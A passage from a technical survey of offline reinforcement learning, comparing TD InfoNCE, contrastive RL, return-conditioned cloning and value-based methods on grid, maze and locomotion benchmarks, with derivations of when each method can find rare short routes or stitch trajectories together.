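If the critic's current estimate makes the office three times as likely after $(s',a')$ as it is in general, the office counts as three positive examples for the step before. The method bootstraps through this weight. Each update treats it as a constant, just as ordinary TD learning does with its target.

The method takes the next action $a'$ from the policy it is currently learning, not from the log. It alternates one training step on the critic with one on the policy. The policy learns to choose actions that make the commanded goal likely, and the critic then estimates the occupancy of the updated policy. Zheng and colleagues prove, for the tabular case with an idealised loss, that the critic converges to the correct occupancy for a fixed policy, and that alternating with policy improvement leads to the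 optimal goal-reaching policy.

### The 95/5 test and the Z-shaped trips

The agent on the grid could move up, down, left or right, or stay still. For each of several start-goal pairs, Zheng and colleagues collected a dataset of size 20,000 in which 95% of trips followed a long path and 5% followed a short one. They trained both methods for 50,000 gradient steps and then tested each policy on the same start and goal.

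The results are drawings of the paths the two policies took, with no success rates. In these examples, TD InfoNCE takes the short path, and contrastive RL follows the long one that dominates the data. The drawings don't show how often either method would do the same with other paths or random seeds. The path lengths are not stated either.

A companion test used the same grid and the same amounts of data and training, but no recorded trip led from the start to the goal. The trips ran in Z shapes across the grid, and the policies had to reach goals on the same edge as the start. TD InfoNCE joined parts of different trips into a C-shaped path, while contrastive RL failed to reach the goal.

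The Z-shaped test is easier to interpret. Contrastive RL's positive examples are pairs of states from the same trip, and none of them linked these starts to these goals. The TD version can stitch together trips that share a square, and could do so even if it only evaluated the behaviour policy. Many researchers treat stitching as characteristic of TD methods, as *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) does, but *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025) reopened the question of whether Monte Carlo methods can also stitch.

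The data in the 95/5 test, however, included complete short trips, and contrastive RL still missed the short route.

### How much data each method needs

Zheng and colleagues describe the 95/5 result as off-policy reasoning, meaning the method can estimate the results of a different policy from the one that generated the data. They also present the result as evidence that TD learning makes better use of limited data.

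A separate experiment tested the second idea on the same grid, where the true occupancies could be calculated. An agent moved at random, and each method predicted its future positions. All methods evaluated this random policy, with the TD methods using the SARSA form of the update, so none had the advantage of evaluating a better policy. With 100,000 recorded steps, the TD methods had lower errors than contrastive RL.

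They then varied the size of the dataset from 1,000 to 10 million steps, again training for 50,000 gradient steps each time. TD InfoNCE needed far less data than its rivals to reach the same error:

| Rival method | Steps for the rival | Steps for TD InfoNCE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive RL (Monte Carlo) | 10,000,000 | 6,500 | about 1,500 |
| C-learning (TD, with a yes-or-no loss) | 10,000,000 | 77,000 | 130 |
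| Successor representation (TD, with a table) | 10,000,000 | 520,000 | almost 20 |

Bootstrapping cannot fully explain TD InfoNCE's advantage, since it also outperforms C-learning, which bootstraps too. C-learning's critic evaluates one candidate at a time instead of choosing among many. Zheng and colleagues changed the differences between the two methods one by one and traced most of the gap to this one. The ratios also depend on where they are measured. Each is based on how much data TD InfoNCE needed to match the other method's error on the largest dataset, so a method whose error stopped falling early would get a very large ratio.

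This is good evidence that TD InfoNCE predicts a fixed policy more accurately. But accurately predicting what the behaviour policy does can still lead to the wrong route, as it did for the greedy Monte Carlo and TD learners in the two-fork example.

### The advantage disappears in the largest mazes

Zheng and colleagues also ran TD InfoNCE on AntMaze, the walking-robot mazes from the comparison of one-step RL and implicit Q-learning. AntMaze has three maze sizes with two datasets each. The scores are percentage success rates, and the ranges are standard deviations over random seeds.

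| Task | TD InfoNCE | Contrastive RL | Difference | Implicit Q-learning | Goal-conditioned cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped maze | 84.9 ± 1.2 | 79.8 ± 1.6 | +5.1 | 87.5 | 65.4 |
| U-shaped maze, diverse | 91.7 ± 1.3 | 77.6 ± 2.8 | +14.1 | 62.2 | 60.9 |
| Medium, play | 86.8 ± 1.7 | 72.6 ± 2.9 | +14.2 | 71.2 | 58.1 |
| Medium, diverse | 82.0 ± 3.4 | 71.5 ± 1.3 | +10.5 | 70.0 | 67.3 |
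| Large, play | 47.0 ± 2.5 | 48.6 ± 4.4 | −1.6 | 39.6 | 32.4 |
| Large, diverse | 55.6 ± 3.6 | 54.1 ± 5.5 | +1.5 | 47.5 | 36.9 |

TD InfoNCE has a clear lead over contrastive RL in the medium mazes, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to dynamic programming, where values are passed back step by step, letting a TD method combine trips. The lead disappears in the large mazes, where one difference is slightly positive, the other is slightly negative, and both are well within the noise. If combining trips mattered most, it should have helped most in the large mazes, since their routes are the longest. Bootstrapping may have a drawback that also grows with distance, because each estimate includes errors from the next.

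TD InfoNCE and contrastive RL also differ here in more than the source of their values. Zheng and colleagues took the contrastive RL scores from the earlier paper by Eysenbach and colleagues, whose version for these tasks used a yes-or-no loss instead of InfoNCE, took the lowest score from five critics, and had networks with two hidden layers instead of TD InfoNCE's four. With two critics, contrastive RL scored 41.6 and 49.3 in the large mazes. Using five raised those scores by 7.0 and 4.8 points, several times the difference between TD InfoNCE and contrastive RL on the same tasks. Eysenbach and colleagues suggested that greater capacity, not TD learning, might be the key to harder offline tasks.

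Contrastive RL does not simply copy the majority, either. It beat goal-conditioned cloning on every task in the table and implicit Q-learning on five of the six, though the second comparison is less even because implicit Q-learning had no hindsight relabelling. *TD or not TD* (2018) had already provided evidence that Monte Carlo values can work well with neural networks. It compared TD learning with Monte Carlo estimates over a limited number of future steps, and the Monte Carlo version performed well even with rare and delayed rewards, where researchers had expected it to be weak.

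### Which policy the critic evaluates

The rest of this argument is analysis, not a finding of the paper. TD InfoNCE and contrastive RL have the same best critic for a fixed policy, given unlimited data from that policy. If the two methods choose different routes, at least one of these conditions must not hold.

The most obvious difference between contrastive RL and TD InfoNCE is which policy they evaluate. On a fixed dataset, contrastive RL always evaluates the behaviour policy, and Eysenbach and colleagues show that training this way amounts to one step of approximate policy improvement. TD InfoNCE then evaluates the improved policy and improves it again, as policy iteration does. In the two-fork example, this extra round revealed the short route.

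That might seem to settle the matter, but the 95/5 test is simpler than the two-fork example. Suppose each dataset holds exactly two paths. The short one runs along one edge of the grid in 4 steps, and the long one goes round the other three edges in 12. At the start, every trip that took the first action was short, and every trip that took the other was long. With a discount of 0.9, and an agent that stays at the goal, the occupancies are

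$$0.9^{3} = 0.729 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.9^{11} = 0.314.$$

As at M in the two-fork example, each action belongs to only one path, so the 95/5 split does not affect the action values. A greedy policy on exact Monte Carlo values would therefore take the short path. This holds even if the two paths cross, as long as neither crosses itself, because each action at every fork still belongs to only one of them.

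If the datasets had only two paths each, one round of policy improvement should have been enough, so the choice of policy to evaluate would not explain why contrastive RL failed. A variety of long and short paths that shared squares and actions could explain the failure, because an action's value would then be a blend, like that of B in the two-fork example. Zheng and colleagues refer to "a long path" and "a short path" in one place and to long and short paths in the plural in another, so their description fits either reading.

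### What else could favour the long path

The free factor $c(s,a)$ may also explain the result. A policy that picks the action with the highest score $f$ maximises the occupancy divided by $c$. In the example with 4 and 12 steps, a factor 2.4 times as large for the short path's action would be enough to reverse the choice, and InfoNCE would not penalise this. To address this problem, Eysenbach and colleagues added a small penalty that pushes $c$ towards 1. TD InfoNCE avoids it by training the policy on $\ell(g)$, in which $c$ cancels. Zheng and colleagues do not specify how they trained the policy for contrastive RL on the grid.

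However, an arbitrary factor should favour the short path about as often as the long one. It could explain an occasional wrong turn, but it does not explain well why a method follows the majority in every example shown.

Errors in the network's fit would have a more consistent direction. The critic compares two vectors of 16 numbers, both scaled to length 1, so every score in the paper's formula lies between −1 and 1. One candidate can therefore be weighted at most $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as heavily as another. That range is too small for a grid where some squares are certain to follow an action and others never do. A network that can't fit everything will mostly fit what it sees most often, which here is the long path. TD InfoNCE has the same limitation, though, so this would explain the difference only if bootstrapping made the errors less harmful.

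A cloning term could also pull the policy towards the majority. Zheng and colleagues describe one for AntMaze, with a weight of 0.1, but not for the grid. Even if they used it there, the best policy would still take the short path 88% of the time, given the occupancies above and the form of the term that Eysenbach and colleagues use.

Sampling error, the remaining possibility, also looks unlikely. If the dataset's 20,000 samples are individual steps, trips end at the goal, and no trip visits a square twice, then a trip on this grid can have at most 24 steps. The dataset would therefore contain at least 833 trips, about 42 of them on the short path. Chance would move the short path's share of trips by only about 0.8 percentage points either way, and all the short trips have the same outcome. With batches of 256, the 50,000 training steps would also sample the first step of the short path more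 than 25,000 times.

### Rare events made of common steps

TD learning has a large statistical advantage for some rare events. In *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, Cheng and Weare (2024) worked out when this happens for a fixed policy evaluated with a table of $n$ states. The quantity to predict might be the chance of a crash or the time until a machine breaks down.

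An example shows where the advantage comes from. A driver has to take the correct turn at ten forks in a row, each with a probability of one half, and a single wrong turn ends the trip. The chance of getting through is $1/1024$. A Monte Carlo estimate counts successful trips. A dataset of 1,000 recorded turns covers about 500 trips from the start, and 61% of the time none of them will succeed. Another method uses the same number of turns but records 100 at each fork, so it doesn't need a complete trip. The share of correct turns at one fork will be off by about 10%, and multiplying the ten shares together gives an estimate that is typically off by about a third.

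Cheng and Weare analysed a form of TD learning that does this in general. It counts how often each state leads to each other state and solves the equations that link their values. The number of trips the Monte Carlo method needs is often inversely proportional to the probability it is estimating, and can grow exponentially with the number of states, $n$. Under their assumptions, TD learning needs at most on the order of $n^3$ observed steps for the same relative accuracy.

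They illustrated this with a chain of up to 80 states that has three regions where the agent tends to linger, so crossing from one end to the other is very rare, although every single step towards it is fairly common. The TD estimates had errors that grew more slowly than $n^3$ as the chain got longer, while the Monte Carlo errors grew exponentially. For predicting an outcome at the end of a trip from single recorded steps, their bound on the relative variance (scaled by the number of samples) is

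$$\frac{\sigma_i^2}{u(i)^2} \;\le\; \sum_{k \ne \ell} \frac{S(k,\ell)}{\mu(k)\,Q(k,\ell)^2}.$$

$u(i)$ is the value of state $i$, and $S(k,\ell)$ is the probability of stepping directly from $k$ to $\ell$. $Q(k,\ell)$ is the probability of getting from $k$ to $\ell$ by any path before returning to $k$ or ending the trip. The sum runs over starting states $k$ where the trip has not yet ended. Rare steps do little damage if more common paths connect the same states, because $Q$ is then much larger than $S$.

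The bound has $\mu(k)$, the share of samples that start in state $k$, in its denominator, so it grows as any state becomes rare in the data. The $n^3$ result assumes that no state's share falls below some fixed fraction of $1/n$. Cheng and Weare broke this assumption when they drew their samples from the states where the chain naturally spends its time. The errors of TD learning then also grew exponentially, and with 80 states the method usually failed to produce an estimate.

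The random-walk test on the grid is close to the favourable case. The agent wanders everywhere, so the data contain plenty of steps from every square. A long trip between two particular squares is rare, but it is made of common moves. This fits the large gain in data efficiency that Zheng and colleagues measured on this test.

The 95/5 datasets are closer to the unfavourable case. With the same trip counts as before, a square that only the short path crosses would account for about 0.2% of the recorded steps, compared with 4% if all 25 squares were equally common. The theory does not imply that TD learning needs fewer examples of a rarely visited square than a Monte Carlo method. It also covers only the evaluation of a fixed policy.

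### Experiments that would separate the causes

The most useful missing control is TD evaluation of the behaviour policy alone, which would keep the TD InfoNCE loss but take the next action $a'$ from the dataset instead of the current policy. Zheng and colleagues already used such targets in their accuracy test. If this version also took the short path, bootstrapping, or the way it trains the network, would be enough to find that path without repeated policy improvement. If it took the long path, the advantage would come from evaluating the improved policy.

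A second control would vary the ratio from 50/50 to 99.9/0.1. With exact values and only two paths, contrastive RL should take the short path at every ratio. If the trained network switched to the long path at some ratio, that ratio would show how strongly frequency affects it. Repeating the test at the same ratio with more data would show whether sampling error caused the switch. TD InfoNCE should also fail at some ratio, but finding it would require testing more than one.

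Training both policies on the same normalised score would also help, because it would rule out the factor $c$, as would reporting success rates over many seeds and layouts. There appears to be no published replication of the 95/5 test, although the grid has only 25 squares and repeating the test would take less compute than most experiments in the field.

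## Policies that are told what return to aim for

In the two-fork example, return-conditioned cloning took the rare short route every time, without bootstrapping or policy improvement. Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) found that this can happen only when the data contain whole trajectories with a high return, the user asks for the right return, and the environment is close to deterministic. Under these conditions the method is attractive because it doesn't use Q-learning and so avoids some causes of extrapolation error, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

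### Why a rare return can be enough

The reweighting formula from the two-fork example follows from the training objective. With unlimited data and a flexible enough policy, the training loss is lowest when the policy's probabilities match the frequencies of the actions among recorded steps with the same state and return. Bayes' rule splits those frequencies into two factors:

$$\pi(a\mid s,G)=P_\beta(a\mid s,G)=\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(G\mid s,a)}{P_\beta(G\mid s)}.$$

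The fraction is above 1 for actions that led to the requested return more often than the state as a whole did.

Write $f(s_t)$ for the return still requested at step $t$, so that $f(s_{t+1}) = f(s_t) - r_t$. If nothing is random, an action always earns the same reward and leads to the same next state. The chance of earning $f(s_t)$ after taking $a_t$ then equals the chance of earning $f(s_{t+1})$ from $s_{t+1}$. Multiply the policy's probabilities along a route, and each numerator cancels the next step's denominator:

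$$P_\pi(a_1,\dots,a_H \mid s_1)=\frac{\prod_t\beta(a_t\mid s_t)\;\mathbb{1}[\text{the route earns } f(s_1)]}{P_\beta\big(G=f(s_1)\mid s_1\big)}.$$

The right-hand side is the route's share of the trips that earned exactly the requested return. The policy behaves as if it had been cloned from only those trips. In a deterministic world, it is therefore optimal whenever the user requests the best possible return and that return has nonzero probability in the data.

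*Top-percentage cloning* sorts the trips by return, keeps the top few per cent and clones those. On the two-fork dataset, keeping the top 2% gives a perfect policy. Keeping the top 10% adds eight trips that took A, so the clone takes the short route only 20% of the time. The user has to know roughly how rare the good trips are, just as a user of return-conditioned cloning has to know what return those trips earned. Brandfonbrener and colleagues derived similar guarantees for the two methods. The main difference is that return-conditioned cloning also trains on the poor trips. This helps if those trips contain useful information about how to act, but the policy must be able to represent many levels of performance at once.

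### Luck makes rarity matter again

Their main theorem allows a little randomness. Suppose each reward lies between 0 and 1, a trip has $H$ steps, and any step departs from its usual outcome with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Let $\alpha$ be the probability of the requested return in the data, or *return coverage*. Then the policy falls short of the request by at most

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2.$$

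Unless $\varepsilon = 0$, the bound grows as the requested return becomes rarer. If 2% of trips earned the requested return and each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, the bound is $0.52H^2$. No trip can earn more than $H$, so the bound guarantees nothing for trips of two or more steps.

One of their examples shows that the failure allowed by the bound can actually happen. A policy makes a single choice between two actions. The good action gives a return of 1 with probability 0.9 and the bad one with probability 0.1, and otherwise the return is 0. Only 10% of the choices in the dataset are the good action, so each action accounts for half of the returns of 1, since $0.1\times0.9 = 0.9\times0.1$. A policy asked for a return of 1 therefore picks each action half the time and averages 0.5, while always taking the good action would average 0.9. Asking for 0, the only other return in the data,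 gives a worse average.

A greedy policy on Monte Carlo values chooses correctly here, because it compares an average of 0.9 with an average of 0.1. In the two-fork example, by contrast, averaging hid the short route and conditioning on the return revealed it. Conditioning treats every high return as something the driver can repeat, which is wrong when the return came from luck rather than the driver's choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the result as a preference for actions with a high upper tail over actions with a high average.

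### Return coverage and state-action coverage

The cancellation also assumed unlimited data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues built a deterministic example with four states to show how much data the method can need. From the first state, a good action leads to a state where the right choice gives a reward of 1 each time, and a bad action leads to one where the right choice gives only 0.5. In either state, the wrong choice ends all further reward. The recorded drivers pick the good and bad first actions equally often, then make the right choice one time in ten in the good state and half the time in the bad state.

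Earning $k$ in the good place takes $k$ right choices, so its probability shrinks like $0.1^k$. In the bad place it takes $2k$ right choices, but each is much more likely, so the probability shrinks like $0.5^{2k} = 0.25^k$. For any whole number $k$ from 1 up to $H/2$, most of the trips that earned $k$ therefore went through the bad place, and asking for $k$ makes the policy more likely to go there too. To get the good action, the user has to request more than $H/2$, which is impossible to earn in the bad place. The probability of such a return is at most $10^{-H/2}$, or one trip in ten billion when $H = 20$. Even that trip would earn only about 10 of the 19 points available.

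Q-learning can work here with an ordinary amount of data. About one recorded trip in twenty includes the step that gives a reward of 1 and leads back to the same place. If the learner uses the same table entries at every time step, it can learn that the step is worth repeating even if no recorded trip repeats it 19 times.

The general bounds reflect this. Leaving out constants and approximation errors, and assuming a deterministic world, the shortfall from the best policy is at most of the order of

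$$\underbrace{H^2\,\frac{C_f}{\alpha}\left(\frac{\log|\Pi|}{N}\right)^{1/4}}_{\text{return-conditioned cloning}}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \underbrace{H^2\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|F||\Pi|)}{N}}}_{\text{dynamic programming}}.$$

$N$ is the number of trips, and $\Pi$ and $F$ are the sets of policies and value functions the learner can choose from. $C_f$ measures how much more often the return-conditioned policy visits a state than the data do. The dynamic-programming bound, which Brandfonbrener and colleagues took from earlier work, depends on *state-action coverage*,

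$$C=\max_{s,a}\frac{P_{\pi^*}(s,a)}{P_\beta(s,a)},$$

which compares how often the best policy $\pi^*$ takes each action with how often the data do. The square root on the right looks better than the fourth root on the left, but it belongs to a version of the algorithm that nobody can run efficiently. The practical version has a fifth root.

Neither method has an advantage in coverage on the two-fork dataset. Two trips in a hundred earned 0.9, so $1/\alpha$ is 50. The best policy always takes B, which 40% of recorded trips took, a ratio of 2.5. It also always takes the hop, which 2% of recorded trips took, so $C$ is 50 as well. The hop occurs only on trips that follow the whole short route, so it is as rare as the 0.9 return. Both numbers would be 20 for the 95/5 grid datasets if each contained only two paths.

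$1/\alpha$ and $C$ differ widely when the steps of a good route are common but seldom occur together. In the earlier route with ten fifty-fifty forks, if anyone who takes a wrong turn rejoins the route before the next fork, $1/\alpha$ is 1,024 and $C$ is 2. In the four-state example with 20 steps, $1/\alpha$ is at least ten billion, while $C$ is about 340, because the best policy takes the rewarded step 19 times per trip and the recorded drivers took it 0.056 times on average.

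Apart from coverage, dynamic programming demands more of the network. A return-conditioned learner only has to represent a good policy, while a Q-learner has to represent the optimal values and the result of every update along the way, a condition called *Bellman completeness*. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) constructs a family of deterministic worlds with simple optimal values but rewards that vary irregularly from state to state. A Q-function that starts at zero equals those rewards after its first update. A two-layer Q-network therefore needs a number of hidden units that grows in proportion to the number of states, whereas a return-conditioned policy needs only a fixed number, provided the data include an expert trajectory.

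### When no single trip contains the route

A return can also be missing from a dataset of any size. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example with two streams of data, which can be set in the town with the bakery. Drivers in one stream start from the housing estate. Half of them turn towards the bakery, and everyone who gets there stops, so the whole stream earns 0. Drivers in the other stream start elsewhere, pass the bakery and go on to the office, which earns 1. The policy is then tested on driving from the estate to the office.

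No trip from the estate earned a return of 1, so the data contain no example for a policy to copy when the user requests 1 there. If the user requests 0, the policy turns towards the bakery half the time and then stops there, as the estate drivers did. If the user changed the request to 1 when the car reached the bakery, the car would get to the office on half of its attempts. This fails for a decision transformer, which conditions on the whole history of the trip, because no car that came from the estate went on to earn 1. Q-learning uses the second stream to give the bakery a value of 1 and passes that value back to the estate. If the streams are the same size, $C$ is only 4, while $1/\alpha$ is infinite.

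Zhou and colleagues generalized this result. They showed that any return-conditioned method that looks only at the current state will fall short by at least half a point of reward in some deterministic world, when trained on some dataset that contains every action in every state. Such a method trains on states, actions and the return still to come, but not on individual rewards. Two worlds with different rewards can therefore produce identical training examples but require different actions.

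A neural network might still generalise to returns it never saw, so Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with a simulated ball on a plane with a wall. Some recorded trips went from the start up the board, and others went from the left side to the goal. RvS, the return-conditioned method with a simple network, joined the two and did almost as well as the value-based methods, while the decision transformer failed completely. Then they added a third kind of trip that left the start in another direction, which made that direction the most common choice. RvS now failed too. Its earlier success had come from following the majority until it reached a state where the return pointed to the goal. (One of the value-based methods, TD3+BC, also struggled with the distracting trips, and its cloning term is a likely reason.)

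### The ring of fire and the human hand

Brandfonbrener and colleagues used the same simulated ball for a cleaner test of return coverage. The goal was a region in the centre of the plane, and the data came from a random walk that drifted towards the top right. They kept this behaviour policy and changed only the rewards. A *dense* reward rose gradually as the ball approached the goal. A *sparse* reward was 1 inside the goal and 0 elsewhere. The "ring of fire" reward was also 1 inside the goal, but −1 for each step in a ring around it.

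The ring covers a larger area than the goal, so a random walk that reached the goal had usually lost more points on the way than it gained there. Hardly any recorded trips had a positive return, although many individual moves were useful. The return-conditioned methods never learned to earn a positive return in this version, and they also struggled with the sparse reward. They did well with the dense reward, though not as well as implicit Q-learning. Since the same random walk produced the movements in every version, the decline is good evidence that the scarcity of high returns was the problem.

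The value-based methods won on most of the datasets in D4RL, a standard offline collection, and by a wide margin on the AntMaze tasks. But on a task where a simulated hand manipulates a pen, the return-conditioned methods beat TD3+BC, which was highly unstable. Implicit Q-learning was steadier and scored about the same as RvS, and the decision transformer beat both of them. The pen data consisted of only 25 human demonstrations, all fairly good, with frequent rewards, so high returns were easy to find, but most of the hand's possible positions were missing. On a version with 5,000 expert demonstrations, the value-based methods recovered.

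These comparisons used three random seeds and reported the best of four settings for each method. They are better evidence for the theory's general direction than for any precise ranking, because the pen datasets differ in quality as well as size.

### Building the missing trips

Several later methods try to keep supervised learning and add the ability to join trajectories. In *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers use "stitching" for three different abilities: preferring a rare good path to a common worse one, evaluating and improving policies other than the one that produced the data, and connecting a state and a goal that never occur in the same trip. They argue that both SARSA and Q-learning find rare paths because TD methods can assemble more examples of a short path from pieces of other trips. The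 two-fork dataset contained no such pieces, and TD evaluation missed the short route.

Their own method addresses unconnected states and goals. It takes a training example for goal-conditioned cloning, finds a state in another trip that is close to the example's goal, and replaces that goal with a state from later in the other trip. In the town, an example of driving from the estate to the bakery becomes one of driving from the estate to the office. The method finds close states by grouping similar states before training. It learns no values, so it doesn't use dynamic programming.

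To test it, Ghugare and colleagues had to build new maze datasets, because most of the start-goal pairs in the D4RL mazes already occurred together in training. This overlap makes it less certain that a failure on AntMaze is a failure to stitch. In the new mazes, RvS and the decision transformer did poorly, and the augmentation improved RvS on five of six tasks. Neither ten times as much data nor more layers helped the decision transformer much, as one would expect if the problem is that the data lacks a certain kind of example.

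The augmentation does not favor short routes, however. In the two-fork dataset, it would create more examples of taking B to reach the goal, but the hop would remain as rare as before among the examples at M. The augmentation also depends on a good measure of distance. Ghugare and colleagues used straight-line distance, which can be small between two points on opposite sides of a wall. Lei, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization*, found that the augmented policy often produced paths that crossed walls.

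Zhou and colleagues instead build whole new trips. They train one network to predict what each action does and another to clone the behaviour policy, then run the clone inside the learned model to simulate trips. In the bakery example, a clone trained on both streams will sometimes turn towards the bakery and, on some of those trips, continue to the office, even though no driver did both. They keep the simulated trips whose predicted return is higher than that of every recorded trip, and train a return-conditioned policy on them. The method uses no Bellman updates.

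They tested this in a maze where half the recorded trips took a long detour to the goal and half covered only the beginning of a better route. The best recorded return was 71.8. Their method averaged 91.5, compared with 57.2 for the decision transformer and 34.8 for conservative Q-learning. On three robot-arm tasks that required joining two phases of movement, it succeeded 48%, 51% and 68% of the time. The cloned policy alone succeeded 7%, 38% and 61% of the time, so cloning accounted for most of the success on the last task.

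Simulation makes trips easier to generate but doesn't make good ones more likely. In the four-state example with 20 steps, an accurate clone in a perfect model would still need around ten billion simulated trips to find a useful one. In random worlds, keeping the trips with the highest simulated returns also selects for luck, a problem Zhou and colleagues leave open.

Another kind of augmentation invents actions that nobody took. Schmähling, Burkhardt and Windisch (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Data Augmentation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study positioning tasks such as aligning a camera lens with a sensor. Their recorded trips come from simple routines that adjust one direction at a time and often overshoot. If a routine moves right, then up, then slightly left, adding the three movements gives one direct move to the same place. The program adds this move to the dataset when

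$$\gamma G_j - G_i + r_{j-1} \;\ge\; c\sum_{k=i}^{j-1}\lVert a_k\rVert.$$

Here $G_i$ and $G_j$ are the returns from the beginning and end of the section to be skipped, $r_{j-1}$ is minus the distance left to the target at the end of that section, and the sum is the length of the original path. The constant $c$ allows for the error of adding up movements when the system's response isn't quite linear. When the response is linear, this error is zero, and Schmähling and colleagues prove that every combined move is an improvement as long as each step of the routine gets closer to the target.

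Adding combined moves to the data creates short routes even where the log has none, which changing the objective cannot do. But it works only where movements can be added together. For example, a driver can't replace "two blocks north" and "one block east" with a single diagonal, because buildings are in the way. The method is also not strictly a repair to supervised learning, because it feeds the new data to conservative Q-learning, which already uses dynamic programming. The added moves improved that algorithm's policies in most of the simulated tasks but failed in one where the system's response was discontinuous.

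### Choosing a better return to request

The other repairs leave the trips as they are and change the return the policy aims for, but this may have little effect on the policy's behavior. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, varied the requested return for several versions of the decision transformer and found large gaps between the requested and achieved returns. On HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, performance barely changed with the requested return.

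One solution is to train a critic alongside the policy. During training, the requested return is raised or lowered slightly, and a penalty applies if a higher request produces an action that the critic rates lower. The critic learns from a temporal-difference (TD) target that takes the next action from a policy given a raised request, so the target reflects better behaviour than the average in the data. This restores bootstrapping and a form of policy improvement.

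A policy that responds to the requested return still needs a sensible one. In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran RvS with three fixed requested returns, set at 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1 of the way from a random policy's return to an expert's. They compared this with a method that chooses the requested return separately in each state, by estimating the best return that any recorded trip earned from there.

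| Dataset | Request 0.7 | Request 0.9 | Request 1.1 | Best return seen from each state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 43.1 | 36.8 | 25.5 | 42.2 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 65.0 | 96.2 | 106.5 | 100.8 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 65.1 | 69.2 | 106.2 | 105.2 |
| Total over nine datasets | 490.6 | 523.7 | 502.7 | 601.9 |

Requesting a high return helps when the data include expert trips and hurts when they don't. Choosing the requested return by state performs close to the best fixed request on all three datasets in the table, without a search for that setting. On the two-fork dataset, this method would request 0.9 at S and take the short route.

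When the state space is large, the program has to estimate the best return by regression, and the rarity of good trips matters again. Liu and colleagues recommend estimating a high quantile, for example the return that 99% of trips from a state do not exceed. In a small maze where 10% of the recorded trips reached the goal, the program could join trips using the 0.95 quantile but not the 0.85 quantile. When 1% of trips reached the goal, the 0.99 quantile worked but the 0.90 quantile did not. Implicit Q-learning had a similar threshold in the two-fork example, where its expectile had to exceed 0.94.

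This version uses no dynamic programming, and it can stitch only to a limited extent. At the estate, the best return seen is 0, so the car turns towards the bakery half the time. Only when it arrives does the request change to 1 and send it on to the office. Liu and colleagues therefore propose relabelling the returns before training, working backwards through each trip:

$$\tilde g_t \;\leftarrow\; \max\big\{\,r_t + f^*(s_{t+1}),\;\; r_t + \tilde g_{t+1}\,\big\},$$

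where $f^*(s_{t+1})$ is the best return that any trip achieved from the next state, according to the previous round of labels. One round changes the label of the estate-to-bakery trips from 0 to 1, and the policy then turns towards the bakery every time. After $H-1$ rounds in a deterministic world, the policy is the best one possible using actions in the data. Liu and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary dynamic programming because each round uses returns already present in the labels, without needing the optimal values in advance. It is bootstrapping all the same, since an estimate for the next state replaces what happened on the rest of the trip, and the max adds policy improvement.

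On the medium-sized AntMaze tasks, the version without relabelling scored between 0.2 and 3.4 out of 100, depending on the network. Adding a learned Q-function to the policy's training raised the score to about 50 on the one medium dataset where they tried it. This would suggest that the task requires dynamic programming, but Lei and colleagues reached 49.0 and 51.7 on the medium tasks without bootstrapping. Over all six AntMaze datasets their method totalled 316, compared with 126 for the decision transformer and 432 for implicit Q-learning. (They reported the best score from each run, which flatters a method whose performance fluctuates.)

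Their policy conditions on a value instead of a return. One network estimates $Q^\beta$ from the returns that followed in the recorded trips. An expectile regression then estimates the highest such value available in each state, and the policy conditions on that estimate at test time. This amounts to one round of policy improvement on Monte Carlo values, so the policy would take A on the two-fork dataset. Liu and colleagues' method would find the short route there because it conditions on the best single return.

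On AntMaze the ranking is reversed. A likely reason is that complete, efficient trips are scarce in those mazes, so the best recorded return from a state gives little guidance. A value network can combine information from many partial trips through similar positions. But Monte Carlo training itself gives a state no credit for a goal that no recorded trip from that state reached, so any stitching must come from how the network generalises between states.

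## Locomotion data with 1% to 50% good trajectories

Hong and colleagues showed that value-based learners can also follow the majority. They used four simulated robots that earn rewards for moving forward (Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d). For each robot, they mixed trajectories from a random policy with a smaller share from a good one, then trained three value-based algorithms on the mix. All three learned policies that earned far less reward than the good trajectories in the data. *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting* (2023), an earlier paper with the same first author, had attributed such algorithms' poor performance to the low-return trajectories.

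### The 72 mixtures

Good trajectories made up 1, 5, 10 or 50% of each mixture. They came either from an expert policy or from a "medium" one, which performs about a third as well. With four robots, that makes 32 datasets. Hong and colleagues built another 32 by cutting the trajectories into segments of 10 to 50 steps, so that recordings began at many different poses and speeds. A final eight datasets hold 50,000 steps each, a twentieth of the usual size.

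The three algorithms were conservative Q-learning (CQL), implicit Q-learning (IQL) and TD3+BC. CQL stays close to the data by adjusting its value estimates, while IQL does so by cloning recorded actions, giving more weight to the valuable ones. TD3+BC trains a policy to maximise a learned Q-value minus the squared distance between its action and the recorded one.

A random policy scores about 0 here and an expert about 100, so the average trajectory in a mixture with 10% expert data scores roughly 10. CQL averaged 24.5 across the four robots on these mixtures, TD3+BC 31.2 and IQL 50.5. On Walker2d, CQL and TD3+BC scored about 3, worse than the average trajectory they learned from. TD3+BC still scored only 8.7 on Walker2d when half the trajectories came from an expert, while IQL scored 109.2.

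These percentages are shares of trajectories. A trajectory can end early, for example when a robot falls, so the good ones may make up a larger share of the recorded steps.

### How a penalty can overrule correct values

In the two-fork example, a policy held near the data could choose the detour even with exact values, if the temperature was too high. CQL's penalty has a related effect, but it changes the values themselves. At a single junction, let $y(a)$ be the correct value of an action and $\beta(a)$ its share of the data. With a table and fixed targets, CQL minimises

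$$\alpha\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(a)}-\sum_a\beta(a)\,Q(a)\Big]+\sum_a\beta(a)\,\big(Q(a)-y(a)\big)^2.$$

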